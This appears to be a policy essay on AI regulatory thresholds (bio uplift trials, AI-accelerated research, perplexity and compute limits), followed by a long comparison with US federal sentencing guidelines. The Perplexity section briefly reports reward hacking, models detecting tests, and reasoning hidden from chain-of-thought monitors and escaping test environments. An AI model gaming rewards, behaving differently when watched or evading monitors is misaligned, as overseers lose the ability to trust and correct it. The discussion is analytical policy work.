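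In one trial in the first half of 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Graders scored the plans, and Anthropic divided the average score of the group with Claude by that of the internet-only group. It judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

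With Claude Opus 4, the assisted group averaged 63 percent and the control group 25 percent, a ratio of about 2.5, which put the model below the lower cut-off. Anthropic still released it in May 2025 under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with such weapons. The company explained that it hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

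I think Anthropic was right not to rely on the ratio, because it is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the people without Claude had averaged 20 percent instead of 25, the same score in the assisted group would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the lower cut-off. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 in that trial, however dangerous it was, because with a control score of 25 percent even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4.

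Two months later, OpenAI also took a precautionary approach, treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability under its own policy without definite evidence that the product met the definition. Both companies needed good evidence to treat a model as below a threshold, but not to treat it as having crossed one. This is easier for a company that pays for the extra safeguards itself than for a regulator, whose mistakes fall on others.

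Fixed tests then lost most of their role. When Anthropic revised its policy in early 2026, it explained that its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer use the results to argue that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial helped less than hoped because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports in which it uses many kinds of evidence to reach an overall judgement.

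Anthropic's most important threshold today concerns AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models hadn't reached the threshold.

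Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the question from inside the company. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80 percent of the extra progress, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just below the twofold threshold. If the threshold applies to the total pace, Anthropic is about at it.

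People who know the evidence well disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading of the report and the policy, it seems to have done so already. Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence in the public version of the report, including the parts METR found most persuasive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

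"Two years of progress in one" is hard to measure because there is no agreed unit of progress and no record of how fast Anthropic would have moved without its models. The figure makes the policy sound more definite than it is, since applying it depends almost entirely on the judgment of whoever interprets it. Choosing who that should be is a question about discretion as much as measurement.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

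In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed returning to a simpler measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to exceed a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His example of a milestone for going past a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

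Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss in the scaling laws, so lower is better. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, his figures convert into the probability that a model gives, on average, to the next piece of text.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
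| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These steps look tiny, but each came with abilities that nobody had predicted from the number. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step. Pachocki admits it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, and he doesn't know which ones will appear in the next window.

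The case for perplexity over compute is fairly good. Better training methods lower perplexity even when compute stays the same, so a perplexity limit would reflect efficiency gains. It would also avoid some problems of capability tests. Models get better at predicting text gradually, and developers can measure perplexity before starting reinforcement learning, so a limit could apply earlier than one on finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, backed the idea in an OpenAI essay a week later. They call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want developers to use it alongside other evaluations. They would make progress past the first limit depend on how well people can monitor the models, and they accept that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgement.

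The biggest objection is that perplexity leaves out everything after pre-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made it in detail on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's figures, publishes Anthropic's own curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the numbers that he set side by side:

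| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on the capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models gained 22 points with almost no change in perplexity. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The pattern is similar but smaller for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

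Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. He replies, in effect, that pre-training creates the abilities and later training draws them out, so perplexity measures what a model could become. This is plausible for surprising new abilities, which worry him most, but it doesn't much help a regulator decide whether o3, as it exists, needs extra safeguards.

Kaplan also fears that a limit would distort developers' choices. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, and perplexity would be easy to manipulate. Worse, companies that couldn't pre-train further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing the task. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated measure of misbehaviour has fallen as its pre-trained models have grown, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.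 If that pattern is real, limiting pre-training would hold back the safer kind of progress. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which could produce the same figures.

He concedes, in Pachocki's favour, that a model with stronger pre-training can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contained when asked to. If the danger is that people lose the ability to monitor models, perplexity may track that danger more closely than it tracks general capability. Kaplan thinks that the models that do the monitoring could keep up if developers make them stronger in proportion, and that they could still catch specific misconduct such as escaping a test environment. Nobody has shown this for models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, because none has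 been released.

He instead proposes a mix of post-training benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, auditors based inside the company, and a waiting period before a new model helps develop its successor. The first two have the same weaknesses as other capability tests. The main attraction of the auditors and the waiting period is probably that they don't depend on a score.

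IT之家 reports from the same exchange that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. If the California and New York statutes count operations in the same way, most of these models fall below their threshold for a frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but for this reason thought it much better than compute alone.

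Comparing companies would be the hardest part in practice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the labs' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which no rival can use. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so an average per token isn't equivalent across models. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

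A regulator could avoid some of these problems by keeping a secret collection of recent text, running every company's pre-trained model on it and measuring the error per character instead of per token. It would still have to choose the text, and a collection heavy in computer code would favour companies that train mostly on code. It would also have to set a cut-off, which nobody has yet done. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should sit or when it should take effect.

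## What did rigid numbers do in United States sentencing?

Compute thresholds are too new for anyone to have studied their effects over decades, but the numbers used in United States federal sentencing can be studied over that long a period. Since 1987, federal judges have calculated prison terms from tables in which a gram of a drug or a dollar of loss can change the sentence by months or years. Researchers have large sets of individual case records that show how judges and prosecutors used those tables.

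### The problem the numbers were meant to solve

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to the maximum Congress had set for the crime, and didn't have to explain the choice. A parole board later decided how much of the sentence the prisoner would serve. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked this system in the early 1970s. As Covey recounts, Frankel complained that judges had little training in sentencing and no rules for weighing the facts, so they responded to the same facts in conflicting ways.

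Frankel helped organise an experiment to test this. Researchers sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in the region around New York and asked what sentence each would impose. In one case, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose 3 years. The other answers were spread widely between the two, so the disparity couldn't be due to just a few eccentric judges.

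The experiment probably exaggerated the disparity between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) point out in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the judges answered by post, without seeing a defendant or hearing any lawyers. A later analysis found that much of the variation came from different assumptions about parole. If two judges both wanted a robber to serve three years, one might write down three years and the other nine, because the second expected the robber to be paroled early.

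Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. Its main sponsors were Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat who disliked unequal treatment, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican. Many conservatives also thought judges were too lenient. The Act abolished parole and created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that judges would have to follow. The guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987.

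### From grams and dollars to months

The guidelines use a grid of 258 boxes. The 43 rows are offence levels, which measure how serious the crime was, and the six columns measure the defendant's criminal record. Each box gives a range of months, and the top of the range is usually about 25 percent above the bottom. Level 22 means 41 to 51 months for a defendant with little or no record, and level 43 means life in prison whatever the record.

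For drug crimes, a quantity table turns the weight of the drug into a starting level. For fraud, a loss table adds levels based on how much money the victims lost. Judges then add or subtract levels for other facts, such as a gun or a leading role. The levels work more like multipliers than additions, because six extra levels roughly double the sentence.

Until 2005, judges had to stay within the range unless one of two exceptions applied. The more common one covered defendants who helped convict others, and a judge could use it only if the prosecutor asked. Anderson and colleagues report that in the mid-1990s it applied in nearly 20 percent of cases. Judges could also depart from the range in unusual cases that the Commission hadn't adequately considered, which they did another 10 to 12 percent of the time.

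Mandatory minimums are separate rules that override the grid. Congress began passing many of them in the mid-1980s, mostly for drug crimes. If the grid gives 40 months and the statute requires 60, the judge must normally impose 60.

### Judges became somewhat more alike

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over time, each judge should receive a similar mix of cases, so a lasting difference in average sentences reflects the judges. Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges before and after the guidelines, counting acquittals and dismissed cases as sentences of zero. Two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93.

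This is good evidence that the guidelines worked, but the effect was modest. Sentences grew longer over the same period, so the gap fell by about a third in percentage terms but only a fifth in months. The study also left out parole. Prisoners sentenced under the old system often served only part of their terms, so the gap in time served may not have narrowed.

An earlier study by the Sentencing Commission grouped cases by the factors in the Commission's own guidelines and found that sentences within each group varied less than before. Anderson and colleagues object that this showed only that judges were following the guidelines more closely. If the guidelines left out something important, the Commission would have counted it as an improvement when judges ignored it too.

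Some early supporters changed their minds. In 1987 Stephen Trott, a senior Justice Department official, urged the Commission to leave judges very little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and he wrote to the Commission's chairman that "the cure is worse than the disease". In a 1996 survey, 73 percent of federal trial judges thought mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. Judges naturally like having discretion, but Trott's letter is harder to dismiss because he had argued against it.

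### Five grams of crack, five hundred of powder

Congress set the best-known American sentencing thresholds in 1986. Trafficking 5 grams of crack cocaine carried a minimum of five years in prison, while the same minimum for powder cocaine began at 500 grams. The ten-year minimums began at 50 grams of crack and 5,000 grams of powder, also a ratio of 100 to 1. Crack is made by cooking powder cocaine with baking soda and water, so a dealer could cross a threshold without buying more cocaine.

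Congress used the type and weight of a drug as a proxy for the harm a dealer did, and the burden fell very unevenly by race. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, examined about 50,000 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015, in which 83 percent of defendants were black and under 8 percent were white. In 1995 the Sentencing Commission proposed treating crack and powder cocaine alike, but Congress rejected the change. In August 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which left the powder thresholds about 18 times as high.

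Sentences still jump sharply at 28 grams. This table compares two defendants who each have one minor earlier conviction and whose cases are otherwise identical.

| | 27 grams of crack | 28 grams of crack |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the grid | 41 to 51 months | 51 to 63 months |
| Range from the grid after a guilty plea | 30 to 37 months | 37 to 46 months |
| Mandatory minimum | None | 60 months |

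If both plead guilty, the grid alone adds seven to nine months for the extra gram. The mandatory minimum adds far more, since the first defendant can expect at most 37 months under the guidelines and the second will normally get at least 60. There are exceptions for people who help prosecutors, and for those who have a limited record and disclose everything they know, but a defendant with nothing useful to offer may not benefit from the exception for helping prosecutors.

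### The numbers become advice

In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, another case that depended on a quantity of crack. A jury found that Freddie Booker had 92.5 grams, which, with his criminal record, gave a sentencing range of 210 to 262 months. The judge decided that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams. This raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge imposed 30 years.

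The Supreme Court held that this violated Booker's right to a jury trial, because the judge was bound to consider a higher sentence on the basis of a fact that no jury had found. *Fifty Shades of Gray*, a *Yale Law Journal* article on white-collar sentencing, explains that the Court struck out the two provisions that made the guidelines mandatory. Judges must still calculate the range and take it into account, but they may impose a different sentence if they explain why. The Court could instead have kept the guidelines binding and required juries to decide the quantities.

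*Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policy, as well as because a case was unusual. The range for Derrick Kimbrough, a crack dealer, was 228 to 270 months. The trial judge thought the guidelines' ratio between crack and powder cocaine had produced a disproportionate result and gave him 180, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The judge could not have gone lower, because two mandatory minimums still applied after *Booker*. In *Challenging the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Policy Grounds*, Savage and Shah (2007) suggested that defendants in business crime cases could make similar policy arguments.

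### A fraud that went off the chart

Richard Adelson, the president of Impath, a cancer-testing company, discovered that its accounting staff had been overstating its financial results. He concealed the fraud and signed false filings. The jury convicted him only on charges from the later part of the scheme. In *United States v. Adelson*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2006) sets out how he and the prosecutors each calculated the offence level.

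| Reason for points | Prosecutors | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for fraud | 7 | 6 |
| Financial loss | 28 | 24 |
| More than 250 victims | 6 | 6 |
| Officer of a public company | 4 | 4 |
| Leading role | 4 | 4 |
| Sophisticated methods | 2 | 2 |
| Endangering the company's finances | 2 | 0 |
| Obstructing the investigation | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 46 |

The loss figure mattered most, and it was very uncertain. Impath's share price fell 88 percent when the company revealed the fraud. Prosecutors counted the full $260 million that shareholders lost. An accounting professor testifying for Adelson said nobody could tell how much of the fall the fraud had caused. Rakoff estimated that Adelson should have foreseen a fall of at least 20 percent, and calculated the loss as 20/88 of $260 million, or $59 million. Impath had 16.6 million shares, so a fall of just over $3 a share was enough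 to pass $50 million and add 24 levels.

The nine levels between the two totals made no difference, because every level above 42 means life. The only limit was the combined legal maximum of 85 years for the five convictions, and Adelson was 40. When Rakoff asked whether the government really wanted him to die in prison, its lawyer replied that the government's position was "slightly more nuanced than that". The prosecutors had suggested 15 to 30 years as an alternative.

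Rakoff sentenced Adelson to 42 months in prison. He also ordered him to repay $50 million, with $1.2 million due at once and 15 percent of his gross income due after prison, and banned him for life from running a public company. Adelson had joined the fraud late, and the share price hadn't risen during his part in it. More than 100 people had written to the court about his good character. The law requires a sentence no longer than necessary, and Rakoff cited research suggesting that fairly short prison terms deter white-collar criminals. He also objected to the table itself, because the Commission had given great weight to quantities that are easy to measure without explaining why they deserved it.

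Adelson's sentence was close to what the guidelines would have implied without the 24 levels for loss. His total would have been 22, which gives 41 to 51 months. Rakoff didn't reach his figure that way, but the comparison shows that one proxy, loss, accounted for the difference between about four years and life. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, reports in its *Comparative Fraud Case Table Endnotes* that an appeals court affirmed the sentence in 2008.

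*Fifty Shades of Gray* describes another fraud defendant, Olis, whose sentencing range rose from 15 to 21 months to 292 to 365 months because of the loss table. In *United States v. Parris*, also a fraud case, Block explains why he sentenced two men to 60 months each when the guideline range started at 360. The guidelines also don't distinguish between cases that pass the top of the scale. Vollrath (2010), in *Losing the Loss Calculation*, notes that they treated Adelson's conduct as substantially identical to that of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud for many years.

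### What judges did with their discretion

Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist, found that differences between judges in the same court roughly doubled after the guidelines became advisory. Her measure differs from the one Anderson and colleagues used, so the two results can't be combined directly, but a doubling would probably cancel most or all of the earlier improvement.

Discretion can also produce bad decisions in individual cases. *United States v. Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026), a federal appeals decision from August, describes a man who pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress and their families. The guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months in prison. The prosecution, the probation office and the defendant all asked for probation, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". Within days the man threatened a former federal official. One case doesn't show that departures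 from the guidelines usually go wrong, and binding judges to the guidelines to prevent cases like this would also have imprisoned people who would not have reoffended.

The effect of discretion on racial disparities is less clear. Covey cites research suggesting that judges' discretion probably reduces them, and other studies found that they grew when the guidelines took effect. Tuttle cites work by Yang and others showing that racial gaps widened after judges gained more discretion, with the increase concentrated at mandatory minimums, where judges had the least. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) explain that the evidence is confusing partly because most studies compare defendants with the same recommended sentence. That recommendation already depends on the prosecutor's charges, the plea bargain and the facts that both sides agreed, so these studies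 miss any unfairness at those stages.

### Prosecutors and the 280-gram line

In 1983 Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar who later became a judge, imagined a rule requiring prosecutors to take every cocaine case above 50 grams and no others. He predicted that people would change their conduct to exploit it. Tuttle's study shows that prosecutors did something similar after 2010, when the threshold for the ten-year minimum sentence for crack rose from 50 to 280 grams.

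The share of federal crack cases involving 280 to 290 grams rose from about 0.5 percent before the change to about 3.8 percent afterwards. Apart from the threshold, nothing makes 280 grams a natural quantity, so this increase is much better evidence of the threshold's effect than a cluster at a round number would be. The share rose by 3.4 percentage points for black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.3 points for white defendants.

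The figure for white defendants is based on only 544 people sentenced after 2010, about nine of whom were in the 280-gram group. Because these numbers are so small, Tuttle ran 500 simulations in which white defendants fell into that group at the same rate as the others. Only six produced a gap as large as the real one by chance. Before 2010, the distribution of amounts between 60 and 280 grams was almost identical across races, so a difference in how much people sold is unlikely to explain the gap.

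Prosecutors can influence the weight because it isn't limited to what the police seized. They can use an informant's testimony about earlier sales, or hold one member of a group responsible for drugs that others sold. Tuttle found no cluster at 280 grams in records of drug seizures but a clear one in prosecutors' case files. Roughly 20 to 30 percent of prosecutors accounted for the cluster. Those who moved to another district tended to keep clustering cases at the threshold, and their new colleagues then began to do it more often.

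Most of the extra cases at 280 grams seem to have come from between 50 and 280 grams. If prosecutors had instead been lenient, agreeing to record 280 grams for dealers who had sold much more, there should have been a matching fall in cases above 290 grams, but there was none. The cluster was also larger in cases that went to trial, where there was no plea bargain to explain it.

These decisions substantially lengthened defendants' sentences. After 2010, people recorded with 270 to 280 grams received 9.6 years on average, while those recorded with 280 to 290 received 11.4. An earlier study had found no such jump, and Tuttle also finds none when using only that study's two years of data. The jump appeared once the guidelines below the threshold became more lenient and the mandatory minimum made more difference.

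In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that triggers a mandatory minimum. Until then, a judge only had to find the fact more likely than not. The share of case files recorded at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–13 to 6.8 percent in 2014–16. The estimated drop right after the decision is large but imprecise, and it isn't statistically significant when Tuttle looks only at the 60 days on either side. The fall fits the theory that some of the recorded weights would not have convinced a jury.

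Tuttle also found a larger racial gap in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. This suggests prejudice but can't prove it, because the searches were measured by state, not by prosecutor. The 2010 law still cut crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average, and they would have fallen further if some prosecutors hadn't worked around the new threshold.

### Correcting the tables

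The Commission can amend its guidelines every year by sending changes to Congress by 1 May. The changes normally take effect on 1 November unless Congress blocks them. In 2025 the Commission removed most of the manual's separate provisions on departures, which judges needed less after *Booker*, and reduced the weight of drug quantity for people with minor roles.

The main change in 2026 was to raise the dollar thresholds by roughly 36 percent. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had last adjusted them in 2015, and its *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) explains that a given loss now reflects somewhat less harm than it did then. The lowest loss that adds any levels rose from $6,500 to $9,000, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026). A $600,000 fraud used to add 14 levels and now adds 12. For a defendant in the lowest criminal-history category, with no other adjustments,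 that lowers the sentencing range from 37–46 months to 30–37.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* (2026) estimates that the new figures would have shortened the sentences of 1,680 people in fiscal year 2024. They would have affected 23 percent of cases under the main fraud guideline, reducing those sentences from an average of 35 months to 28. Many people sentenced shortly before the change therefore received longer terms mainly because nobody had updated the table. *Inflation as Good News* (2026), from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advised defence lawyers to consider asking for sentencing dates after 1 November.

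The Commission left the structure of the loss table alone. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that it rejected a proposal to remove half of the 16 tiers. The Commission also deleted 26 factors that no court had applied in the previous five years, some of which may never have mattered. Mandatory minimums are much harder to correct because only Congress can change them, and it took 24 years to raise the thresholds for crack.

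### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dean Ball has compared AI thresholds to those in bank regulation, and Cohere's policy paper has compared them to the one for low birth weight. Sentencing is another useful comparison because there is a long record of how officials behave when they must apply a fixed number.

Training compute, like drug weight and financial loss, is easier to count than the harm it stands for. In all three cases, lawmakers attached large consequences to particular values without evidence that harm changes at those values. One more gram of crack can add years to a sentence, and 2 percent more training can bring a developer under the EU's heavier duties. Once a figure is in a statute, it may also stay there long after its defects are known.

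But a defendant with 28 grams of crack can spend several extra years in prison, while a developer whose model took just over 10^25 FLOP to train takes on extra testing and reporting and can contest the classification. The strongest objection to mandatory minimums, that they imprison people for too long, doesn't apply to a duty to file a report.

Sentencing also involves far more cases than AI regulation. The Commission had complete guideline information on 58,526 sentencings in fiscal year 2024, handled by judges all over the country. Lawmakers wanted tables partly because a defendant's sentence depended on which judge was assigned. Very few companies train models near the compute thresholds, and in Europe a single body supervises them and can examine each one, so there are not many separate judges who might disagree. Preventing favouritism is therefore a better reason for a fixed number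 in AI than consistency between officials.

AI thresholds also go out of date much faster than sentencing thresholds. A gram of cocaine is the same amount every year, and the loss table needed an increase of 36 percent after eleven years of inflation. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, a compute threshold goes out of date by the same proportion in under four months. An annual amendment process would be quick by the standards of criminal law but could still be too slow to keep AI thresholds current.

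The clearest warning from sentencing is that limiting one person's discretion can give more to someone else. The guidelines and mandatory minimums restricted judges, so prosecutors' choices about charges and drug weights mattered more. Under the compute thresholds, developers have that discretion because they estimate their own totals. Their incentive is the opposite of a prosecutor's, since they usually want to be below the threshold. *Alleyne* suggests that the remedy is to require better proof of the number, for example through outside checks on developers whose totals are just under the threshold.

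Statistics revealed the problem with the prosecutors, but they are unlikely to do so with large AI models because there are too few of them. Among 40 models, the change of 3.3 percentage points that Tuttle detected would be about one model.

Adelson's case also shows a risk in combining compute with other measures. He received 24 levels for the loss, six for the number of victims and four for being an officer of a public company. A fraud at a public company will usually involve many shareholders and a large total loss, so the guidelines counted much the same thing three times. An AI law that added together compute, training cost and number of parameters would have a similar flaw, because all three mostly measure a model's size. A second measure helps only if it captures something the first one misses, such as how the model performs on a test of dangerous abilities.

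## Where should the line be set?

Judge Rakoff complained that the Sentencing Commission had never explained why the numbers in its fraud table deserved so much weight. The same complaint applies to the training-compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. European negotiators set the first below the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, and American officials set the second above it, but neither group explained how much harm a mistake would do.

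### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that uses a compute threshold may examine a model that turns out to be harmless, or fail to examine one when doing so would have prevented some harm.

Let p(x) be the chance that a model trained with x operations needs scrutiny. Let c_f be the cost of needless scrutiny, which covers the developer's paperwork, any delay to a useful product and the officials' time. Let c_m be the cost of a miss, which is the harm that an examination would have prevented. If the regulator examines the model, the expected cost of error is (1 − p(x)) × c_f. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p(x) × c_m. Examining is the better choice when

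(1 − p(x)) × c_f < p(x) × c_m

If p(x) rises with compute, the line therefore belongs at the value of x where

p(x) = c_f / (c_f + c_m)

Suppose failing to scrutinise a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as scrutinising a harmless one. The line should then be set where the probability that a model is dangerous, p(x), is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. About nine in ten models just above the line will be harmless. This doesn't mean the line is too low, because scrutinising the one dangerous model prevents enough harm to offset the needless scrutiny of the other nine.

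A regulator needs the curve p(x) to convert that 10 percent into a number of operations, but nobody has measured it. For illustration, suppose the odds that a model needs scrutiny (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) rise in proportion to its compute and reach one to one at 10^27 FLOP. The table shows where the line would then fall for four hypothetical duties.

| Duty | Cost per model (c_f) | Harm prevented (c_m) | Chance at the line | Line (FLOP) |
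|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $500,000 | $4,500,000 | 10% | 1.1×10^26 |
| Notification that prevents as much harm as a review | $50,000 | $4,500,000 | 1.1% | 1.1×10^25 |
| Notification that prevents a fifth as much | $50,000 | $900,000 | 5.3% | 5.6×10^25 |
| Notification that prevents a twentieth as much | $50,000 | $225,000 | 18% | 2.2×10^26 |

If one duty costs a tenth as much as another and works equally well, that justifies a threshold a tenth as high. Cheaper duties usually prevent less harm, so their thresholds should fall by proportionally less than the cost. A nearly useless form should not have a low threshold, even if it costs little to fill in.

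By this reasoning, existing law looks backwards, because Europe attaches its heavier duties to 10^25 operations while California attaches much lighter ones to 10^26. Both can be right only if European legislators, compared with California's, think that failing to cover a dangerous model is worse, that their duties prevent much more harm, or that models become worrying at a smaller size.

The formula is hardest to use for the disasters that worry legislators most. California's statute counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. If the duties cost a developer $700,000 and would prevent a loss of that size, they are worth imposing on any model with more than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of causing it. No regulator could establish such a small chance from experience. If officials examined 33 similar models and found nothing wrong, the true chance could still be almost 9 percent. The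 choice of line rests largely on judgement about rare events, so two people who agree on the formula can set very different lines.

Tests can help to estimate the curve, though they can't determine it exactly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest adjusting a compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than any earlier model needed. They would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They also want the threshold to stop training runs, so needlessly catching a useful model would mean losing it. A threshold that stops training needs a much higher chance of harm, or a much worse harm, to justify it than one that only triggers paperwork.

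### When the examiners run out of time

The formula applies to each model separately, so the number of models has not mattered so far. It matters once there are more models than officials can review.

Suppose an office can examine 15 models a year, and 40 have a better than 10 percent chance of needing scrutiny. The office should take the 15 likeliest. If the last of these has a 30 percent chance, the working line sits at 30 percent, however firmly the formula says 10. With the costs of the full review in the table, examining one more model at about that level would save 0.3 × $4,500,000 − 0.7 × $500,000, or $1,000,000. Call this saving v. The line for a busy office is then

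p(x) = (c_f + v) / (c_f + c_m)

By the same calculation, if the office could add a sixteenth examination for less than about $1,000,000, the legislature would do better to hire more staff than to raise the threshold.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues give much weight to how many models regulators can examine. They argue that a compute threshold is best at picking out the most advanced models of the day and poor at tracking a fixed level of ability as methods improve. They would aim to cover roughly the top 10 to 20 models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the lower threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would occupy examiners needed for the newest models. They also worry about its effect on research institutions and smaller developers.

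One forecast estimated how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, the intervals run from 25 models to 2,007. This makes it hard to plan, because an office could end up with too many staff or far too few.

Erben and colleagues more or less concede a weak point in the recommendation. They list how many models the authorities can thoroughly evaluate as an open question, and they allow that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover more than the frontier. The case for 10^26 therefore depends on a limit on evaluation capacity that they couldn't quantify.

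### How many models each line catches

The best public count, kept by Epoch AI, stops in mid-2025 and lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, with another 22 that Epoch couldn't rule out. That is close to the bottom of the interval in the study. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace the total would be around 70 by December 2026.

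Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate. Counting down that list shows what other lines would have done at the time.

| Line (FLOP) | Models at or above it, of the 25 with an estimate |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 |
| 2×10^25 | 16 |
| 3×10^25 | 12 |
| 5×10^25 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 2 |

A regulator who wanted to cover the top 10 to 20 models in mid-2025 should have set the threshold between 2×10^25 and 4×10^25. On Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and perhaps a few more, since Epoch gives no figure for eight of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4 might have fallen below it, because Epoch marks its estimate of 1.5×10^26 as speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. Across its database, Epoch treats a "confident" estimate as accurate within a factor of 3 and a "speculative"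 one within a factor of 30, so any count of models above a threshold is uncertain when some estimates are close to it.

Erben and colleagues were presumably thinking ahead, and forecasts from about the same time support them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method and projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. On these forecasts, a threshold of 10^26 would cover roughly the intended number of models for a year or so around 2026 and then too many.

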